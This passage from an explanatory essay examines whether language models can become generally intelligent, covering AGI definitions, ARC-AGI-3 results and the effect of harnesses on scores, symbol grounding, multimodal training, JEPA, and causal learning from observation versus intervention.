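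Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet. A machine that tried every possible program would eventually learn anything computable, though it might take billions of years. The important difference between a person and a chess engine is how many kinds of things each can learn in a reasonable time, which is a matter of degree. If LeCun is right about people, then all intelligence is restricted to some domain, and this restriction is not a criticism specific to language models. LeCun also objects to language models on the separate ground of how much text leaves out.

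### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Companies and researchers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for very different things. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions by two questions. One is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count, from literally anything down to the important things that people can do. They require a definition to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they find something wrong with all the well-known ones, including a recent one from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025):

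| Source | Definition in brief | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments, including every computable one | No finite system could be good at all of them |
| Chollet | Acquires skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Human skill is "general" only in a limited sense |
| Hassabis | Can do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Takes people as the standard and leaves out physical tasks |
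| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult | Human cognition isn't general |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | The list of tests would never end |

They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. The emphasis on learning is sensible because we can measure how fast a system learns a new task. But "important" is no easier to define than "general", and many people already use "AGI" to mean a system that could learn every important human skill.

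In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues interpret them as saying that language is sufficient for intelligence, and disagree. Goldfeder's group cites a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more mixed verdict by scoring models separately on ten abilities taken from psychologists' work on human intelligence. The scores were very uneven. GPT-5, released in 2025, did well at general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

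One could accept all of these scores and still side with Chen and colleagues, but only by denying that a system must have every ability of an educated adult to be as intelligent as one. That seems reasonable for the coffee test, which a paralysed person would fail. It is less obviously reasonable for long-term memory, because someone who couldn't retain anything new couldn't learn most jobs.

### The ARC-AGI tests

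ARC Prize, the organization behind Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests therefore use tasks that need little knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, in which the player must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

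At its launch in March 2026, no leading AI system reached even 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The best systems had nearly perfect scores by November. These are some of the figures in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
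| 15 October | Meta's Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small does nearly as well as the leading models on the first set of puzzles, the grids, but fails almost completely at the games. Its skill on the grids does not carry over to finding rules by experiment, at least under the conditions in which ARC Prize tested it. Someone who saw only its grid scores might therefore overestimate its general ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

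ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of the successful models, which OpenAI released in September 2026, invented a shorthand for each game. One of Astra's plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each command identifies a coloured mechanism and the second gives its new length. In its best-known setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median player who completed the level on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The players came from a group of roughly 500 members of the public.

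The games are two-dimensional and visual, but the model receives each frame as text. A system limited to text could therefore learn the rules of unfamiliar visual games in fewer moves than people needed, which is strong evidence against treating text as a narrow domain.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI. Unlike most of life, the games have a fixed format, definite goals, and rules that involve no chance. A developer could also have a model practise on invented games of the same kind, and no one could tell from the final score alone.

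### Whether the score belongs to the model

Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the games with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another. A harness is the program that shows the model each frame and carries out the move it chooses.

ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike. It carries forward only the notes the model selects and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

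OpenAI had complained about the difference in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again after every move because the harness threw away its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, the model scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed old material. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

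The harness made an even larger difference to Astra. With reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes this difference and points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, even though the two scores came from different harnesses.

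The title of TNW's article goes too far, though, because Astra needed both its own ability and a way to remember what it had found. The adapter contains no information about the games and only preserves what the model has worked out. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored no higher than 38.3 per cent on the public games, although the comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from a different set.

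It is debatable which harness is fairer. A person tested the way the Standard harness tests a model would forget every thought after each move and have to continue from written notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage this. But people rely on their working memory, so it seems odd to deny a machine the same thing when comparing it with them. The Standard harness is better for comparing two companies' models, because it gives both the same help.

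Strictly speaking, nobody can test the network alone, because some program always has to run it. Astra's post-training matters more for the restricted-domain view, because it leaves unclear how much of Astra's ability came from predicting text. Astra's success does show that a system can learn unfamiliar games through text.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's claim that models generalize much worse than people is partly meant to explain a puzzle he raised in his November 2025 conversation with Patel. A model can pass very hard tests, yet when asked to fix a bug in a program, it may introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

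Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose tasks for reward training with the published tests in mind, which would raise scores without improving much else.

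His point about generalization concerns feedback as well as the amount of practice. People can learn without someone marking every attempt. A teenager learning to drive, for example, can sense how well the drive is going and correct mistakes immediately.

Astra's results, which came ten months later, are evidence against one version of his claim. A finished model learning a new game within its context can now need fewer moves than people do. If the claim is about the whole training process, the games don't refute it. Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of data before it saw them, so the second student would still be ahead on that measure.

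### Learning that lasts

A language model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can read at once. Its weights normally stay fixed during use, so it retains what it learns from a prompt only while the relevant text, or a summary of it, stays in that window. Continual learning is learning that continues throughout a system's use.

The simplest substitute is to write things down. A model can keep notes, or a program can condense a long conversation into a summary that the next one starts from. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how much this can achieve within a single game. But a summary keeps only what seemed useful when it was written, and reading about a skill, such as riding a bicycle, is often a poor replacement for having it.

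Developers can also train the weights further on new material, but neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old training data reduces this forgetting but means repeating some of the earlier training.

Some other systems do learn from experience, but they need far more of it than people do. Transformer mentions Waymo, whose self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take about 6.7 million hours. The article's author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. She had already spent years learning to see and move, so the true gap is smaller, but still very wide. Waymo's system also hasn't learned to do anything besides drive.

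Sutskever thinks continual learning changes what people should aim for. He says the term "AGI" arose as a reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, and training on text then seemed to provide the generality they lacked because it improved models at nearly everything at once. But if an AGI must already be able to do every job, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because a person has a foundation of skills and learns the rest when needed. He imagines a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows rather little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

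A system without lasting learning can still be intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and it would be strange to say that he had stopped being intelligent. But he could not have trained as a doctor, because he would have forgotten each lecture by the next morning. A language model with fixed weights would not retain the lecture either, but it could reread the notes each time if someone had kept them.

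## Adding images, sound and sensors

A language model that rereads its notes still receives only text. It has never seen a coconut or handled a rope, and some critics conclude that its words have no meaning except what human readers give them. The obvious remedy is to add cameras and microphones, though these add less if a model can already learn a lot about the world from text.

### The dictionary and the octopus

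Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one character only leads to others. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as people have with ancient scripts, because they know the kinds of things people write about. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way.

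Harnad's solution is to connect some basic words to the senses. To tell horses apart, a person needs internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. To call something a horse, the person also needs a detector for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" attaches to that detector. The person can then learn other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize the first zebra they meet. He was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he suggested neural networks as a way to learn the detectors.

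*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies the problem to language models. It defines meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what the speaker intends. In its thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

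The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. When she then writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only some sticks, the octopus can't give useful help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it much the same message.

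As a prediction about behaviour, this has held up poorly. By 2023, models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Unlike the octopus, which had read only two people's messages, language models have read survival guides and physics textbooks. But Bender and Koller also claim that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning even in principle, and good answers don't refute that. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an octopus whose replies are so good that the islanders never notice the change, and many people would still say that its messages mean nothing to it.

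Bender and Koller give a second example, a model trained on computer programs without ever seeing what the programs do when they run. Real training text does include some of this information, such as tests that check whether a function returns 9 when given 3, and people's complaints about the output they got. Since a program's output can itself be text, a model could learn how programs relate to their output from text alone. The argument is more convincing for words about physical things, such as coconuts, because the things themselves can't appear in text.

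### How a word could refer to something

People use "grounding" for several different things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by it |
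| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. A stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so something still has to make it represent dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to anything.

They take two conditions from philosophers' theories of how mental states come to be about things. First, the internal state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have acquired the function of tracking the thing, through learning or evolution, so that it can misrepresent the thing. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex evolved to respond to edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they respond where there is no edge.

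A language model can meet the information condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned the word through a chain of people, some of whom had been near it. A language model joins that chain by learning the word from its training text.

The other condition is harder for a base model to meet. A base model is trained to predict the next token, so accurately continuing a false rumour counts as a success. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training on human ratings can let a model meet this condition, because raters reward true statements and a false one then counts as a failure. A prompt that asks for a correct answer may have the same effect temporarily.

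If they are right, an assistant's words refer to the world more clearly than a base model's do, and the difference comes from the training objective rather than from images. This is a problem for the view that prediction alone is enough. Raters reward what they *believe* is true, which could be an objection, but children also learn words from adults who are sometimes mistaken, and we don't conclude that the children's words refer to nothing.

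### Whether thought needs senses at all

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, questions whether thought requires the senses, as this debate assumes. He imagines a conscious AI system with no senses, mental images or input of any kind, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. This seems coherent, so he looks for a theory that would rule it out. Some theories hold that all concepts come from the senses, and others that all thinking involves the body or the environment. He finds the evidence convincing only for the weaker claims that *some* concepts come from the senses and *some* thinking involves the body or the environment.

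Chalmers then gives the system text to read. It can now learn who Barack Obama is and think about him, much as people do with politicians they have only read about. It still can't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". He compares it to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has studied colour from inside a black-and-white room but has never seen any. The system would also lack practical knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle.

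Chalmers defends only the possibility of such a thinker, and says he hasn't shown that language models think. But his argument implies that a lack of senses doesn't explain a text-only model's failures in areas such as arithmetic. The restricted-domain view could exclude only concepts that depend on sensing, such as the color red, but experiments suggest that even these concepts are partly available from text.

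### Colour and space learned from text

Red looks more like orange than like green, and the way people use colour words partly reflects this. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen mixes to produce each colour (pure red is 255, 0, 0). GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colour names. Web pages list many such codes, so memory may have helped. Abdou and colleagues (2021) instead examined models' internal vectors for colour words and found that the relations between them corresponded to the relations between the colours in CIELAB, a system designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people.

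Patel and Pavlick also drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". Given examples of a few of these words, GPT-3 could apply related ones, even when the researchers had rotated the grid so that the usual directions no longer held, but smaller models couldn't. Other researchers used several models' representations to predict places' coordinates and whether two countries share a border. Their predictions were better than chance for every model, and best for the larger ones.

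A matching pattern isn't enough for reference. Suppose you know that four towns lie at the corners of a square. Countless other sets of towns form the same pattern, and so do four people around a card table. Something has to tie at least one corner to a particular place. But once a few points are tied to places, the pattern helps fix the rest, as in Harnad's zebra example. Text may therefore supply much of the structure of a domain like colour, and a fairly small amount of sensory data might be enough to connect that structure to what people see.

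### Do vision and language models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of a deeper reality. If they are right, it may hardly matter whether a model learns from text or pictures.

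The test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the pair scores 0.3. Random choices would score about 0.01 on average.

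*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more data. For one vision model and one language model, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs but only 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still well above chance, which also falls as the collection grows. But scores for two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

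A small collection may contain only a few cars, so both models pick the same ones as neighbours. In a large collection, they may make different but sensible choices, with a vision model picking cars photographed from the same angle and a language model picking captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed stable across collection sizes. The two kinds of model group broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain it.

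Huh and colleagues also found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that this trend levelled off for recent ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that poor captions partly explain why. The correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. But they too used only 1,024 pairs at a time, so this trend also concerns broad categories.

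On those careful descriptions, a vision model and a language model that had never been trained together scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They also scored higher than CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

Similarity scores can mislead, though, because a shared design can evidently make networks look alike before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another using a different measure, on which 1 means identical. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612.

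*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) avoids this problem by intervening on the networks. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The vectors from vision and language models mostly line up after a single rotation. The researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of part of an image. This changed the object the model reported there, but not elsewhere in the image. The vision-language model can therefore use what the text-only model learned.

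*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) adds that the two kinds of model share meanings that reflect subtle distinctions people also make. This and the rotation experiment suggest that text carries some information about the visible world. A language model seems to learn roughly which things look alike, but not how one photograph of a car differs from another.

### Putting images into the sequence

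A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, so developers can add any input that they can turn into vectors of the same length. For example, a program can cut a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches (14 rows of 14), each 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch has 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by learned weights to get a vector, and adds information about where the patch was in the image. If a user asks "What animal is this?", the 196 vectors go into the sequence just before those words.

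Many systems first pass the patches through a separate network already trained on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which a simple linear map from a vision network to an unchanged language model was often enough to produce accurate captions, which would be surprising if the two networks had nothing in common. Developers usually cut sound recordings into short slices and turn each slice into a vector.

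A model built this way can read images but still writes only text. To produce images, it needs a finite list of image tokens to choose from. Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, replaces each small region of a 512-by-512 image with the closest match from a learned list of 8,192 patterns. The image becomes 1,024 tokens, which the network learns to predict with the same log loss as words. Each token carries at most 13 bits, so the whole image takes about 13,000 bits, compared with 6.3 million in the original. Chameleon's developers acknowledged that this compression degraded images containing a lot of text.

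Training mixes plain text with captioned images and web pages that contain pictures. Suppose a caption begins "A brown dog asleep on a" and the next word is "sofa". A model that receives only the words might give "sofa" a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. If it also recognizes the sofa in the picture, it might raise the probability to 1/2, cutting the loss to 1 bit. Predicting text can therefore teach a network to interpret images. But if the loss covers only the words, it rewards the network only for noticing what people write down, and few captions mention that a sofa would fall over if it lost two legs.

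### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun thinks a system should learn mainly from the images and video themselves, but not by predicting pixels. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but no program could list every possible image, even at the size of the small one above. That image takes up 150,528 bytes, so there are 256^150,528 possible images of its size.

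A network can make one best guess instead, but this works badly when several things could happen. Suppose a car is approaching a fork and is equally likely to go left or right. A particular pixel will then have a brightness of either 0 or 200. If the training penalty is the squared error, guessing 0 or 200 gives an average penalty of 20,000, while guessing 100 gives 10,000. The guess with the lowest average penalty for the whole picture therefore shows two half-transparent cars, one on each road.

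In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Zhu places such methods among latent-space models, which learn a representation of the world and how it changes, in contrast to models that predict future observations. Training works as follows:

1. A program hides part of an image or video.
2. One network, called an encoder, turns the visible part into vectors. Another encoder does the same for the hidden part.
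3. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the hidden part's vectors from the visible part's.
4. Training reduces the distance between the predicted vectors and the actual ones.

Because only the vectors have to match, the encoders can keep the position of a car and leave out details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a roadside tree will move. But training can also lead both encoders to give the same vector for every input, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. A common way to prevent this is to make the encoder for the hidden part a slowly updated copy of the other one, so that training can't directly adjust it to make prediction easier.

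JEPA doesn't require a model to predict every bit. It is a response to a problem that also affects text, where a model can save as many bits by predicting commas better as by working out who committed the murder in a detective novel. But some things that are hard to predict are still important. A driver watching a distant traffic light may have no idea when it will turn red, and still needs to notice when it does. JEPA's loss also doesn't measure compression, so the mathematical link between prediction and compression doesn't apply to it.

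LeCun's objection to predicting pixels has weakened. Systems that predict image tokens can assign a probability to each of several possible futures, and newer video generators can show a single sharp car on either road. His better argument now is that predicting pixels is inefficient, because a network that has to draw every leaf uses much of its capacity on that detail.

### What a four-year-old has seen

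LeCun also argues from the amount of data. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes of visual data per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He compared this with a language model trained on 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

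The hours are reasonable, at about 11 per day. The rate looks too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated, from recordings of guinea pigs' eyes, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 megabytes for both eyes. (LeCun has since used about 2 megabytes himself.) His figure for text is too low for a large recent model, because an English token averages about four characters and Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15 trillion of them:

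| | LeCun's figures | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Visual data per second | 20 million bytes | 2.5 million bytes |
| Child's total at age four | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 1.4 × 10^14 bytes |
| Model's training tokens | 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 4 |
| Model's total | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 6 × 10^13 bytes |
| Child's total divided by model's | 58 | 2.4 |

So the child is still ahead, but only by a factor of two or three, and these are rough estimates.

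Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By the revised figures, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 150 million bytes and learns very little. LeCun replies that this kind of repetition makes learning by prediction possible, since nobody can learn from random noise. That is true, but it also means that counting bytes is a poor way to measure how much a child can learn from them. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason using touch, hearing and movement.

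A large model reads far more words than any child hears, though. LeCun's comparison is a good reason to think that video holds a great deal of unused training data, but it doesn't show that models need so much text because they lack video.

### Whether seeing helps with anything else

There is little evidence that adding images makes a model better at tasks that involve only words. We might expect such an improvement if images gave the model a generally better grasp of the world. Chalmers points out that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law school exams and other standardized tests both with and without vision, and the scores were usually equal or very close. GPT-4 is now old, and OpenAI revealed little about how it trained the two versions, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

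Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2024) trained small networks from scratch on different amounts of text, with and without matching images. The images helped the networks learn what words mean, but almost only when they had little text. This may be why images help children more than they help large language models, which have so much text that they can learn most of the same relations from it.

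Herbst and colleagues' results fit this too. Across their language models, agreement with a vision model correlated strongly with scores on a science exam (0.73) but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the science exam depends on factual knowledge, which pictures and text can share, while the mathematics depends more on reasoning. Because none of these language models were trained on images, the correlations can't show what such training would do, but they give no reason to expect that it would improve mathematics.

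### Physical and spatial reasoning

Images and video should help most with questions about objects and space. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tested this in 2025 with a method from infant psychology. Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. The researchers showed a network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and scored it as correct when its prediction error was larger for the impossible one.

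V-JEPA, a video network trained by LeCun's method, was right 98 per cent of the time on one set of these videos, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance, as did language models that could take video as input. This is some of the best evidence for predicting representations, but the networks differed in more than their objective. The language models also had to answer questions about the videos, so they might have detected an impossible event without reporting it.

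The result also didn't carry over well to harder videos. Later in 2025, Meta released IntPhys 2, which uses more complex scenes. Most of the models tested performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

In December 2024, Jihan Yang and colleagues tested spatial reasoning with more than 5,000 questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture are. People scored 79 per cent and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45 per cent. Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't help, but asking them to lay out a map of the room first improved their answers about distance, which suggests they had taken in more from the video than they were using without the map.

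All these models are well out of date by late 2026, and the leading systems may do much better. But the results show that a model can take in images and video and still lack the physical knowledge of a small child. The right kind of input isn't enough, just as training on Manhattan's shortest routes wasn't enough for the taxi network to learn the map.

### Watching without acting

Zhu distinguishes models that learn regularities in how things change through passive observation from models that also learn which action led to each change. Most video on the internet offers only passive observation. In cooking videos, for example, someone usually takes the pan off the heat as the milk starts to rise. A network trained on thousands of these videos can predict that a hand will reach for the pan, but the videos may rarely show what happens if the pan stays on the heat.

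More video would fill some of these gaps. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an extreme case in which brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a network is trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would be richly connected to sights, sounds and movements, but the movements would all be other people's. If the recordings left it unclear whether a shelf would hold a heavy box, the network couldn't put the box on the shelf to find out.

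## Adding actions and feedback

A network that put the box on the shelf would learn something it couldn't tell from the recordings. Unlike a spectator, it would also have to account for which events it caused, because an event you cause tells you less about the rest of the world than the same event does when you only see it happen. The standard terms for these two cases are intervention and observation.

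### A barometer and a storm

Suppose storms come on 20 per cent of days, and a barometer reads low on 90 per cent of stormy days and 5 per cent of calm ones. Of 1,000 days, 200 are stormy, and the reading is low on 180 of them. It is also low on 40 of the 800 calm days. A storm therefore comes on 180 of the 220 days with a low reading, or 82 per cent.

Now suppose someone opens the case every morning and pushes the needle down. The reading is always low, but storms still come on 20 per cent of days. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference like this:

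P(storm | low reading) = 0.82

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.20

The "do" means that somebody set the reading instead of observing it. The second number can't be calculated from a log of an untouched barometer, because the same log would fit a world in which low readings cause storms. Pearl concludes that a system trained only on observed data can't reason about actions, whatever its objective.

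Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) answer in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text, unlike the barometer's log, includes people's accounts of what they did and what happened next, so a reader can learn from an experiment someone else ran. Zhu adds that the next-token objective can reward several kinds of prediction about actions. For example, the model has to predict a consequence after "She dropped the plate and it", and the action behind a result after "The plate was in pieces because she had".

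A language model can learn from text that moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. It is harder for the model to keep track of which events it caused.

### A predictor that believes its own guesses

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and the results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

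Then the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, as its predictions suggest, and now predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the right probability is one half. It makes this error because it treats its own guess as though a well-informed expert had made it.

The correction is to leave one factor out of Bayes' rule. Here θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is the result:

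Someone else's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) represents the evidence that an expert's choice gives about what the expert knows. The model's own choice gives no such evidence, so the model should update only on the result.

Ortega and colleagues also try a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model, which doesn't know the best arm, starts by pulling arm 3. Its belief that arm 3 is the best then depends on how it treats its own pull:

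| | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| If the arm pays | 82% | 43% |
| If the arm doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, the model grows more confident that arm 3 is best even when the arm pays nothing. If arm 3 is best, the expert is six times as likely to pull it as if another arm is best, and the pull is a third as likely to pay nothing. Together, these double the odds of arm 3 against any other arm after each failure. In one run of 20 pulls, the model chose arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was best. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was choosing mostly arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

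Animals seem to avoid this problem. The brain sends its sensory areas a copy of each motor command, so that they can distinguish the effects of the animal's own movements from outside events. Ortega and colleagues mention this as a possible reason people can't tickle themselves.

A language model has no such signal by default, since it reads its own tokens the same way it reads everyone else's. Suppose it must give the birth year of an obscure painter and picks 1874 more or less at random. The text now looks as if its writer knew the year, and a good predictor will continue just as confidently. This problem differs from exposure bias, which comes from prediction errors and would vanish if the predictor were perfect. The model with the two boxes predicts the expert perfectly and still goes wrong when it takes the expert's place.

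Ortega and colleagues expect little difference in practice between the two calculations if the prompt makes clear what the writer knew. They also describe a form of training that removes the error, in which the model acts and an expert then says what they would have done in the same position. But this requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved in general when only recordings of experts are available, however many there are.

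### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless got good results from recordings alone. In their first test, five variables influenced one another in a pattern that changed every time. An expert set each variable in turn, observed how the others changed, and then set the one that would most increase a given target. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions from data in which variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly.

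The network then acted for itself in cases where D was on the strongest path to E. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simple rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented on the right ones when it met combinations it had never seen tested.

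This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the two experts differ. The expert with the boxes already knew the answer, and the records didn't show how. Lampinen and colleagues' expert started out ignorant, so the record contained everything that guided its choices. A model can safely imitate someone who is finding out the answer, but it makes mistakes when it imitates someone who already knows it. The web contains plenty of both, from laboratory reports to forum posts that state an answer without saying where it came from.

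The last test used DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained only to predict the next token. In a scene described in words, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determines which choice earns a reward. The model can change an object to make it the odd one out in one feature, then see whether choosing it earns the reward. In the prompt's four examples, the deciding feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape, and the model was then tested on the third.

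Chinchilla could find and use the new feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning, and most reliably with both. So a base model can carry out a simple experiment and act on the result. The setting was easy, though, because the model chose from a short list of actions and the researchers had picked prompts that worked well on the two familiar features. They expect models to learn more robust strategies from training that involves acting than from watching.

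### What a reliable agent must have learned

Those experiments show that a predictor can learn to act sensibly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask instead what a system must have learned if it acts well. They prove that any agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps contains an accurate transition model of its environment, regardless of its design or training.

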